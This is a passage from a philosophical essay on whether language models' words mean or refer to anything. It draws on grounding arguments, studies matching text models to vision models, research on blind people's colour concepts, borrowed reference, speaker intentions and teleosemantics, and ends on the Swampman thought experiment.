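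Piantadosi and Hill's best example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be bigger than a house, or exist only online. If intelligent ants had a postal service, their stamps might be smells. We would recognise all of these as stamps without having considered them before, so a list of the stamps we have come across can't fix the concept's meaning. According to Piantadosi and Hill, what matters is its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. You pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter, and then someone delivers the letter. They argue that text carries a lot of information about such roles, because people with those concepts wrote it. If so, we couldn't tell what a model means from its training data or objective, and would have to look at how its internal states relate to one another.

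This only partly answers Bender and Koller. They define meaning in terms of communicative intents and explicitly allow intents about abstract or imaginary things, so their definition covers "justice". But the stamps show that someone can grasp much of what a word means without having encountered the things it applies to. Mara's chatbot connects "coconut" with water, sloshing, cracks and spoilage, and those connections are a large part of what she knows about coconuts too.

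In the gull example, "Pip" and "Dot" have exactly the same role in the first four messages but name different birds, a difference the reply leaves out. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some words and not for others. They also say that you can work out the reference if you have the right relations between concepts. This seems right for stamps if you already have some contact with letters and payments. If you have no such contact with anything, you are in the octopus's position, and it is unclear how more relations of the same kind would help.

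Their view does fit well with the idea that meaning comes in degrees. People used the word "water" long before they knew that water is H₂O, and their concept became richer when they found out. Nobody thinks the word was meaningless until then. On this view, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Tom could accept this and still say that the missing part is the one he cares about.

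### Whether text and images produce the same map

Søgaard thinks reference itself can come from structure. A model's vectors form a kind of map, in which "coconut" is close to "mango" and far from "telegraph". A network trained only on images has a map as well. If the two maps have similar shapes, we should be able to lay one over the other and find which words go with which pictures. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, explain why the shapes might be similar. Mountains and trails occur together in the world, so they occur together in photographs and in what people write about their holidays.

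Programs can do some matching of this kind. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Aho and colleagues in which a program started with the correct images for 21 words and had to match two new words with two new images. It matched them correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and about 90 per cent when it started with 83 words. As in the dictionary studies, a few words connected to something outside language helped with many others.

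Eichholtz, in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, objects that experimenters who supply pairs to fit the mapping contaminate the result, because they give the system some of the reference it was supposed to discover. But Schnaus and colleagues, whose work Ramidi and Scharp also describe, used no pairs. Their method classified images into ten categories with 51 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. This is close to Bender and Koller's example of a learner with English text and unlabelled photographs. They thought such a learner had no information about what the words referred to, but it evidently has some.

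Ten categories is a small test, however, and the picture is less impressive with more data. Researchers often measure the similarity of two maps by comparing neighbours. They take a set of captioned images, and for each item i they find the k nearest images according to the vision model and the k nearest captions according to the language model. The score for that item is the fraction that the two lists share:

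sᵢ = |Nᵢ(image) ∩ Nᵢ(text)| / k

They then average over all items. If k is 10 and the lists typically have three items in common, the score is 0.3.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found a score of 0.135 for one pair of models on 1,024 captioned images. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million images, the score fell to 0.008, which is still far above chance but means that the two models' lists of neighbours almost never overlap. With only about a thousand images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, so the models agree easily. With millions, the vision model's nearest neighbours are cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. Two vision models kept agreeing as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but organise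 the details differently. They also found that newer, stronger language models no longer matched vision models better than their predecessors did.

The latest results, from November 2026, are slightly more favourable to the structural view. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that stronger language models still match vision models better if the captions are clean and informative. The correlation between this match and a language model's score on a general knowledge test was 0.66 for detailed human-written captions, and 0.59 after the researchers cut these captions to a tenth of their length. There was no significant correlation with ability at school mathematics, which has less to do with what things look like. Some text-only models reached alignment scores above 0.3 with image-only models. This was higher than the score for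 CLIP, a system trained to match images with text, but well below the roughly 0.5 that two models of the same kind reach. The study used sets of 1,024 images, so its results don't answer the worry about what happens with millions.

Predicting the next word may also be a poor way to get a good match. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports a score of 0.184 for a small text model trained with a different method, against 0.154 for a language model more than 600 times its size. But the small model's training text came from images on the web, which may have given it an advantage.

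In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic problem with arguments from structure, in reply to Bertrand Russell. Two things trivially share a structure if we can choose the relations freely. For example, a model might place "coconut" close to "mango" and "telegraph" far from both. We can then pick any three things, say a shoe, Paris and a spoon, and call the shoe and Paris "neighbours" and the spoon a neighbour of neither. These three things now have the same structure as the three words, but nobody would say that "coconut" refers to the shoe. The octopus used the same freedom when he kept swapping words to save his mistake about the gulls.

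Søgaard replies that the distances between a model's vectors are fixed in advance, so nobody can choose relations to fit. This is a good answer for the comparison with vision models. Both models have fixed distances, so these could easily have failed to match, and in the details they do fail. But the comparison only connects words with another model's vectors, which also need a connection to the world. Søgaard calls the connection between words and another model's vectors weak reference, and keeps "strong" for reference to the world itself. To get from weak to strong reference, we need to know which relations between real things count, and fixing the distances inside the model doesn't tell us that. Søgaard also says that the relations have to be interpretable. This rules out the shoe, but it seems to do so by relying on people who already know what the words are about.

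He also requires, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that the match help explain why the system succeeds at its task. This does much more to exclude arbitrary matches, since being like the shoe, Paris and the spoon explains nothing about how a model predicts text. It is disputed whether this requirement is enough. Eichholtz thinks that structural resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that a representation also needs the right kind of history.

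### Traces of truth in text

The third reply is that ordinary text is more than form. People usually try to say what is true, and they often write down what happened when they did something. Programmers do this all the time. They write tests such as

x = 3; assert x == 3

where the second part stops the program if x isn't 3. Since programmers mostly write tests that they expect to pass, someone who read enough of them could start to work out what "x = 3" does. Tutorials go further and print a program's output underneath it. Bender and Koller accept that tests provide a weak form of grounding, but they think a learner could use it only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret tests.

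In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues worked out how much a learner could learn from assertions in the best case. Their learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and always gets a correct answer. It uses the answers to build a representation of each expression, after which it can make no more queries. The learner succeeds if a second program can use the representations alone to tell whether two expressions have the same value in any given context.

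The learner can always succeed if each expression in the language keeps the same value wherever it occurs. Merrill and colleagues call such a language strongly transparent, and simple arithmetic is an example. The learner puts all possible strings in a fixed order and goes through them until it finds one with the same value as the expression. It then represents the expression by that string's position in the list. The search might stop at "8" for both "5+3" and "2+6", so they get the same number, while "5+2" gets a different one.

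The method fails when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which each language has a secret number, M, which may be infinite. Each program in the language sets a number n and checks whether n is less than M. The learner has to represent the expression for this check so that the second program can tell whether it is true for any n. Suppose the learner asks about 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001. The learner has to stop asking at some point, and then it can't tell an infinite M from one just above the largest n it tried. Whichever it assumes, it will be wrong about some programs in one of the two languages.

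Merrill and colleagues take this as support for Bender and Koller, but it supports them less than it seems to. A person who could run these programs would see only whether each check came out true, which the learner already finds out by asking, so she would be stuck too unless someone told her M. The obstacle is that any learner has finite evidence, even one in contact with the world. The standard is also very strict, since a single error counts as failure. If n has an upper limit, the learner can quickly find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues also say that they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

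In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested real networks on a small logical language with symbols for true (T), false (F), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not". They trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 on hundreds of millions of correct equations such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). Then they froze it and trained a simple classifier to judge from its internal states whether two new expressions had the same value. The classifier was right 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with half the time when the network was untrained. When they changed the language so that a symbol's value could flip depending on the expression around it, accuracy fell to about 80 per cent.

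The classifier did no better than guessing unless its training data included equations with the same expression on both sides. So the network did need help with the equals sign, but that help was more text, not the built-in interpretation that Bender and Koller thought tests would require.

Even perfect accuracy here would leave open which symbol stands for truth. The equations alone don't determine that, just as the first four messages don't determine which gull is Pip. Suppose we read T as false, F as true, ∧ as "or" and ∨ as "and". Every correct equation stays correct. The equation above comes to "false = false" on the usual reading and "true = true" on the swapped one.

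A learner that expects people to be truthful could work out which of T and F means true if speakers of this language also wrote expressions on their own, and mostly wrote true ones. The swapped reading would make most of those expressions false, so the learner could reject it. Expecting truthfulness doesn't help with the gulls, because A's first four messages are true whichever gull is Pip.

B has never seen the gulls either. If A never mentioned their beaks, he couldn't say which one is Pip. But when he asks A how Pip is doing, he seems to be asking about Pip, using a name he got from A.

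## People who talk about what they have never perceived

B talks about gulls he has never seen, and people born blind talk about colours. If a word means something only to people who have perceived what it names, then a woman blind from birth means nothing by "red". John Locke held a similar view in the seventeenth century. He thought a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow, but might suppose that "yellow" described how they feel to the touch.

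Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. The blind participants read animal names in Braille and the sighted ones read them in print. Among other tasks, the blind group and the sighted laboratory group sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put both in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' shares. They also scored how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, with higher scores when people used few different words and agreed on them.

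| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour. Sighted people sorted the animals into white, pink, black and grey piles, but the blind group's piles showed no such pattern. If blind people learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, the two groups should have agreed most about colour, because it is the easiest to describe.

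Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe is the odd one out in shape, 65 per cent of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, which would be a good guess about most land mammals. 55 per cent of them said that sharks have scales, as fish do, while most sighted people said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

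Someone who doesn't know which animals are pink may still understand what colour is. Kim and colleagues mention a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who knew that physical objects have colours and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), a later study found that people born blind understand as well as sighted people do that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Emma Barratt explains in a digest for the British Psychological Society that the blind participants could also make inferences about new objects knowing only the objects' category.

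Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups estimated more colours for the objects whose makers would want them colourful. On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, and a sighted participant's at 0.72. One sighted participant explained that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that colours grab a child's attention. A text-only version of GPT-4 gave fairly similar estimates and explained one of them by mentioning the manuals it had "seen".

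Blind people have real gaps in their knowledge of colour. Hauptman and colleagues mention a study in which only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while all the sighted ones did. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes earlier work according to which even blind people who know the colours of fruits and vegetables may not use them when sorting. But these people still mean something by "yellow", since they use the word correctly, reason with it and sometimes make mistakes about which things are yellow.

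A grounding criterion can't demand direct experience for each word. Tom's original complaint was that the chatbot has never come across a coconut, but neither have many people who can talk about coconuts perfectly well, and nobody alive has come across Napoleon.

### Other senses as a starting point

Defenders of the grounding criterion can reply that blind people have still touched dogs, felt the heat of a stove and heard rain. These experiences ground enough words for blind people to learn many others from descriptions, but a text-only model has no such experiences to build on.

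This reply isn't ad hoc, because Harnad's dictionary argument only ever required direct grounding for some words, and sighted people also rely on indirect grounding whenever they learn about an animal from a book. The reply may also explain part of the pattern in the table. Locke thought a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, because touch had already taught her about shapes, but not its colour. Kim and colleagues say their results can't rule this out, though they prefer the explanation that an animal's kind is a better guide to its shape than to its colour.

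But "red" doesn't fit Harnad's account as well as "zebra" does. A woman blind from birth can't put together "red" from things she has felt or heard, because colour has no equivalent in touch or hearing. She may know that red is closer to orange than to blue, and that blood and stop signs are red. But her word picks out the right colour most reliably because she uses it for whatever other English speakers call "red". She can understand that description because she knows what people are and what it is to call something by a name, but her word still depends on sighted people for its connection to red things.

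A blind woman who talks about red relies on other people for the word's meaning, which is very close to what Harnad says about ChatGPT when he calls its words parasitic. Unlike the model, she has some direct grounding, but none of it is in anything red, and it's not obvious why having touched dogs and stoves should allow her to rely on other people for "red". A defender of the grounding requirement needs to explain what that experience contributes. One possible answer is that only someone who has lived among other people can intend to use a word as they do.

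### Borrowing a name

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) adapts an example of this from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy first hears of Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel in fact proved. She repeats the claim to her maths teacher.

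Lucy read on a website that Peano proved a theorem that was actually proved by Gödel, and she repeated this to her teacher. She seems to have said something false about Peano, even though her only belief about him is that he proved the theorem. If a name referred to whoever best fits the speaker's beliefs, her "Peano" would refer to Gödel and she would have said something true. Kripke explains her reference to Peano by a chain of speakers and writers that connects her use of the name to him. She got the name from the website, whose author got it from someone else, and so on back to the people who named him.

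Putnam made a similar point about ordinary nouns. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other English speakers could tell them apart and he was using their word.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words can refer in the same way. People used the words in its training text to talk about things, so the model receives words with a history of use, not bare marks. If the model counts as part of the community that uses "Peano" for Peano, then its "Peano" refers to him too, regardless of what information it has about him.

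Borrowing the name "Pip" from A, as B does, would solve the problem of the gulls, because the octopus could then ask about Pip without being able to say which gull Pip is.

Søgaard thinks that chains of speakers suit proper names better than colour words, and that colour words get their reference more naturally from a model's internal map. The blind woman's use of "red" suggests that chains of speakers can give colour words their reference too.

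### Whether borrowing takes an intention

Kripke added the condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, the name no longer refers to the emperor when she uses it for the aardvark. A language model may not have intentions, in which case it would fail this condition.

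Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be very slight, because many speakers couldn't tell you that they have it. They suggest that it is little more than a general intention to be part of a community of speakers. They admit that they have no clear argument that a model can have this intention, but they see none that it can't.

Millière and Buckner describe two ways of doing without Kripke's condition that speakers must intend to use a name as others used it before. Koch argues that a model's design can replace this intention, since the condition is meant to keep usage consistent and developers build models to reproduce the patterns in earlier use. Pepp drops the condition altogether and holds that mechanical repetition can be enough for reference. She appeals to young children's use of language and to cases in which people refer to something involuntarily, such as when someone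 blurts out the name of a person she had promised not to mention.

The aardvark is weak evidence against either of them. Its owner decided to give the name a new use, which is enough to explain why "Napoleon" stopped referring to the emperor. It doesn't follow that someone who has made no such decision needs a further intention to keep the old use going. So Koch and Pepp seem to have a good case for names a model has picked up from its training text. It is harder to see how either idea applies to a name the model has made up.

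### Photocopies and new names

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), distinguish basic from derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her words have basic meaning, because she has beliefs and intentions. A photocopy of her page has derivative meaning, which comes from her, even if the page blew into a faulty photocopier and nobody intended to copy it.

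They use this distinction to examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models, like libraries, are tools for passing on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's text can have only derivative meaning. But models write sentences that nobody has written before, so it isn't obvious what those sentences could derive their meaning from.

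Lederman and Mahowald approach this by imagining two simpler programs. The first copies single words at random from its training text. Each "Shakespeare" it produces refers to the poet, as a photocopied one would. But if the words happened to line up as "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be a fluke, like sand blown into the shape of writing. The second program takes a sentence and replaces each name with another name from its training text. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564". That is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it does seem to mean something, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

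They suggest that a language model preserves intelligibility. A sentence is intelligible in English if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So the words in a new sentence get their meanings from earlier uses, and the sentence is intelligible because the sentences in the training text were.

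Borrowing names from the training text doesn't explain how a model could use new ones. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was executed. Starlight is plausibly Robespierre, but if nobody in the training text called him that, the model can't have borrowed the name. The problem is worse if a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and then names its parts, because the parts didn't exist before.

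Perhaps some person's intentions supply the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. But models without such training can probably do the task well enough too.
- The developers. But then the same model might produce meaningful names if one team built it as a chatbot and meaningless ones if another team built it to measure the probability of sentences.
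- The user, who asked for a new name for a real person. But a machine that generates random prompts might happen to produce the same request, and they think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre.
- The reader. But suppose a species of frog evolved a croak that sounds like "rain" and is heard only before wet weather. An English speaker could learn from it when to take an umbrella, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

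The objection about the user is not very convincing. Somebody did ask for a name for a real person, and that may be enough for the name to refer to someone. It is much less clear that the name would refer to anyone if no one had asked for it or chosen the topic.

Lederman and Mahowald are more interested in another solution, that models do have intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. The explanation has to be accurate, cover many situations and be easy to use. Saying that a woman wants coffee helps us predict what she will do next, but saying that an apple wants to fall doesn't help us predict what the apple will do. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will probably say that Lu teaches students and reads French. This is hard to predict from the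 model's weights, but easy to predict if we assume that the model believes what we told it.

If interpretationism is right, a model can name Robespierre the way a novelist names a character's dog, by intending to. Lederman and Mahowald think that new names provide some evidence for this, though they have some sympathy for the view that such names don't refer. They stress that interpretationism sets a low bar, since it doesn't require consciousness and may well imply that spiders and fish have beliefs.

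### The bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that anything a language model writes has meaning. They argue that what words mean on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions and related attitudes, and that models lack the right ones. This condition differs from both a grounding criterion and a history requirement. Lucy can intend to talk about Peano although she has had no contact with him, and a camera system might have states that learning had selected for detecting bats without intending to say anything about them.

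Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window", which could refer to a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the animal and says the sentence. It is a baseball bat, and everyone else can see that, so they naturally assume she means the baseball bat, which would make what she said true. But most people would judge that what she said is false. So her intention seems to determine what she said, even when every listener has good reason to interpret her differently. If a model produced the same sentence without any intention, they argue, there would be no fact about which kind of bat the sentence was about.

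They extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous. The same marks could mean different things in infinitely many possible languages, and even actual varieties of English differ. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain, but in Canada it is about footwear. They think an attitude of the speaker's must connect her words with one set of conventions rather than another. The attitude needn't be a conscious thought. Sita has an implicit intention to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal is what explains her saying "bat".

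The premise that meaning requires an intention is more doubtful than Sita's case makes it look. The case shows that a speaker's intention can override the context, but not that the context settles nothing when there is no such intention. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that there is no fact about what "bat" means here. On their account, readers pretend that a competent English speaker wrote the answer, and they choose the animal because that is the reading they can learn from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this pretended meaning "ersatz meaning". But the question was about mammals, and the sentences from which the model learned to put "bat" next to "mammal" were about the animal. If borrowed reference works at all, it is hard to see why these facts couldn't make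 the word refer to the animal.

Skeptics have a better case with names that many people share. When a chatbot tells a man called Muhammad his credit score, the main source of that name in its training text might be the boxer Muhammad Ali, yet it would be ridiculous to say the chatbot was reporting Ali's credit score. This is a good objection to a theory that a name's reference depends only on the training text. But the chatbot presumably got the name from the customer or his bank records, and that source links the name to the right man.

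Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, because a photocopier preserves what the author meant, but they deny that language models do anything similar. They argue that if people had spoken a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings, a model trained on their writing would have ended up with the same weights and produced the same text. They conclude that the model's output doesn't respond to meaning. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from a book in that language. If photocopies have meaning anyway, this argument can't show that a model's sentences lack it. The remaining objection is that models recombine words instead of copying whole pages, which Lederman and Mahowald's account of intelligibility was meant to address.

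The premise that models lack the right intentions rests on several arguments about how models work, and some are weak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it is about an animal or sports equipment, but that is true only of the initial vector, before attention mixes in information from the surrounding words. They also say that a network has no way to distinguish vectors that encode language from those that encode proteins or the brain activity of a fish. But a single neuron has no way to distinguish signals that began in an eye from those that began in an ear, and nobody infers from this that people have no intentions.

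Their argument is stronger when they compare how Sita and a model choose their words. When Sita gives directions, she may hesitate between several phrasings, but they all express the same belief about which train to take. A model picks each token partly at random, so it may contradict itself if it answers the same question twice. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Interpretationists would agree that a model that contradicted itself about everything would have no stable beliefs to express. But developers can turn the randomness off, and people contradict themselves too.

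Their account of implicit intentions also makes the conclusion harder to establish. By that account, a model intends to talk about the animal if an internal state that represents the animal explains why the model writes "bat". Models do have states that differ between the two uses of the word and affect what comes next, but it is disputed whether any of these states represents an animal. So we need to know what makes an internal state about something before we can say whether a model meets the intention requirement.

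### Words that refer and speakers who understand

If a model can borrow reference, then "coconut" in the chatbot's reply refers to coconuts, and the reply's claims about them are true or false. It doesn't follow that the chatbot understands the reply. Kripke and Putnam were explaining how people can refer to things despite ignorance and error, so their theory can't also show that whoever refers to something understands it. Lucy refers to Peano without knowing anything about him, and the word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet even though the photocopier has no knowledge at all. Lederman and Mahowald distinguish what a word refers to from what an agent refers to, and they make claims only about words until they turn to interpretationism.

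Philosophers often describe this as the difference between derived and original intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. Printed words have the derived kind, and Mara's thought about her coconut seems to have the original kind. According to Millière and Buckner, Borg holds that a model's outputs have content because they defer to the community of speakers, but that the model has no original intentionality. Tom could accept all of that and still say the chatbot understood nothing.

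Still, Mara's conversation differs from reading a photocopied biography. Someone who reads the photocopy learns about Shakespeare from the biographer, who believed what she wrote. The people who wrote about coconuts in the training text had never heard of the one in Mara's kitchen, so none of them can have told her that it was probably dry. Mara told the model that her coconut was silent, and something in the model combined this with what people had written about other coconuts. Borrowed reference explains how the words in the answer can be about her coconut, but not whether anything inside the model was about it.

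## The frog and Swampman: why history might fix meaning

When a fly passes a frog, a state in the frog's brain makes it shoot out its tongue. The same happens if someone flicks a small dark pellet past it. We naturally say that the state is about flies and that the frog was wrong about the pellet, but it is hard to explain what makes this true.

The simplest theory is that an internal state is about whatever causes it. On that theory the frog is never wrong. Flies and pellets both cause the state, so it means "fly or pellet", plus anything else that would cause it, and a pellet fits that meaning. Mara wouldn't be wrong either if she took a wooden ball for a coconut. But a state can represent something only if it can be wrong, so on this theory nothing is a representation.

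A state's most common cause need not be what the state is about. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, supposes that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls, because looking up needlessly does a monkey much less harm than missing an eagle. The call would still mean "eagle", even though eagles rarely caused it.

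### How selection makes room for mistakes

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the usual historical definition, a part of an animal has the function of doing F if the animal has that part because similar parts in its ancestors did F, which helped them survive and reproduce. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, and the noise was a side effect. A heart still has this function when it is too diseased to pump. A part can also have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, even though nearly all sperm die without doing so.

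So a function is a standard that something can fail to meet, although nobody set the standard. Teleosemantics uses this to explain how a state can be wrong. In the version that Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed separately in the 1980s, one system produces a state and another, the consumer, responds to it. The frog's visual system is the producer, and the system that controls its head and tongue is the consumer. We can work out what a state R represents in three steps:

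1. Find the behaviour B with which the consumer responds to R.
2. Find the effect E that the consumer has the function of achieving.
3. Find the condition C under which B achieves E.

R represents C. In the frog, B is snapping in a certain direction, E is catching food, and C is the presence of food in that direction. When the pellet goes past, R occurs without C, so the frog's state is false.

This also offers a way off Harnad's merry-go-round, because the consumer interprets the state by acting on it, without needing another representation to specify what the state means.

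### Does learning count as selection?

Evolution never selected anyone's genes for thinking about toothpicks. If evolution were the only thing that could give a state a function, teleosemantics might work for frogs, but it would leave out most of what people think about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes how different theories deal with this, and their other disagreements.

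Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state indicates a condition if, in the relevant surroundings, the state never occurs without that condition. It can acquire this function through evolution or learning. For a time he thought that learning was essential, because of some marine bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake about where there is little oxygen, but one could also say that the magnets only indicate the direction of the magnetic field, in which case there was no mistake.

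In 1986 Dretske concluded that a creature can represent something definite only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. This requirement is too strict, because it implies that the perceptual systems an animal is born with could never be wrong. He later kept the learning requirement only for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

Millikan thinks evolved mechanisms can give functions to new things they produce. Evolution selected a chameleon's colour system for matching its skin to whatever it is sitting on. If it sits on an unusually reddish branch, its new colour has the function of matching that branch, even if no chameleon has ever been that colour before. Similarly, an evolved ability to learn faces can give a state in Mara's brain the function of recognising Tom.

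Papineau accepts this but adds that learning is also a kind of selection, in which a person's responses survive or disappear depending on how well they work. He also counts habits of thought that children pick up from their parents. Nicholas Shea's theory is broader still. In his view, what counts as success for a system depends on its "task functions", which can come from evolution, learning with feedback, or behaviour that helps an organism stay alive.

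Karen Neander's theory is mainly about perception. She holds that a perceptual state represents whatever evolution selected the perceptual system to respond to by producing that state. She leaves it to another theory to explain how more sophisticated concepts are built from these states.

For neural networks, it matters whether selection requires copying. Evolution works on populations whose members reproduce, while training usually adjusts a single set of weights. Justin Garson argues that selection requires only that some things last longer than others because of what they do, as when a brain keeps some of its connections and loses others. If he is right, training can be a kind of selection even though it produces no offspring.

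### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

Jerry Fodor objected that selection doesn't settle what the frog's state is about. Suppose that nearly all the small dark moving things where frogs evolved were flies. Then snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would have fed the frogs equally well. But different answers imply different mistakes:

| If the state means | A fly | A pellet | A flying scrap of meat |
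|---|---|---|---|
| small dark moving thing | right | right | right |
| flying insect | right | wrong | wrong |
| food | right | wrong | right |

The usual reply is that selection depends on which property caused the benefit. Thumping always went with pumping, but only the pumping helped hearts to spread. In the frog's case, though, several properties helped cause the benefit. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, describes the steps. A speck crosses the frog's field of vision and casts an image on its retina, the state occurs, and the tongue shoots out and catches the speck. The speck is an insect, and the frog digests it and lives to breed. The frog needed the speck to be both visible and nutritious.

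Neander thinks that the state is about small dark moving things. A frog's eyes and brain can't detect nutrients at a distance, so evolution can't have selected them for responding to nutrients. Her view fits well with how scientists explain frog vision. But it means that a healthy frog isn't wrong about the pellet, and that supposed mistake is what made history seem necessary. Her theory does allow other mistakes, such as when a frog with a damaged brain tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

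Millikan thinks the state is about food, because snapping helped frogs only when there was food where they snapped. Her critics reply that snapping also helped only when the food wasn't infected and there was no crow standing nearby, and it seems silly to include all that in what the state is about.

Papineau answers that each part of an animal has its own job. If the lungs fail, the blood carries too little oxygen, but the heart isn't at fault as long as it pumps. Likewise, if a frog catches a fly but can't swallow it, its prey-catching system has still done its job. So he takes the state to be about flying insects, not about food or whatever else the frog needs to have offspring.

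Paul Pietroski's kimu are a harder case for Millikan and Papineau. They are imaginary animals whose only enemies, the snorf, hunt them at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a state that responds to red and makes them approach it. These kimu climb hills to see the sunrise better, which keeps them away from the snorf, so the mutation spreads. The state means "red" on Neander's theory but something like "no snorf here" on Millikan's, even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Papineau finds the second reading acceptable if the state does nothing except keep kimu away from snorf. If it also helped them find apples and avoid blood, he thinks it might well mean "red".

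According to Bergman, no solution has won broad agreement, and we may not need one. He suggests that the frog's state has several contents at once, each describing one way the present occasion can resemble the occasions when ancestral frogs succeeded. A frog that snaps at a pellet is then right in one way and wrong in another. The state's contents are still limited, and don't include elephants, for example.

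That seems fine for frogs, which don't have separate thoughts about flies and things that look like flies. It is less satisfactory for Mara, who can wonder whether something that looks like a coconut is one. The ambiguity also matters for language models, because a state that helps predict the word "coconut" could be about coconuts or just about the word. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the states of pretrained models represent which words occur together.

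### A man made by lightning

In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson (1987) imagines that he is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody notices a difference. But Davidson argues that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that he doesn't mean anything by the word "house", because he never learned it.

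Davidson thought that words and thoughts need a history of dealings with the things they are about, but not a history of selection, so he wasn't defending teleosemantics. Millikan had described a similar replica in 1984, and accepted that it would have no beliefs or hopes because it hadn't evolved.

Many people find this very hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers who favour scientific explanations of the mind, in which Swampman was their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics.

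Both sides agree that Swampman lacks some of the thoughts he seems to have. He can't remember Davidson's childhood, for example, because he never had a childhood. They disagree about simpler thoughts. Suppose he is standing in the water, looks at the bank and climbs onto it. If we say that he sees the bank and wants to be dry, we can predict what he will do and whether it will work, just as we could with Davidson. It seems odd to insist that he saw nothing and wanted nothing.

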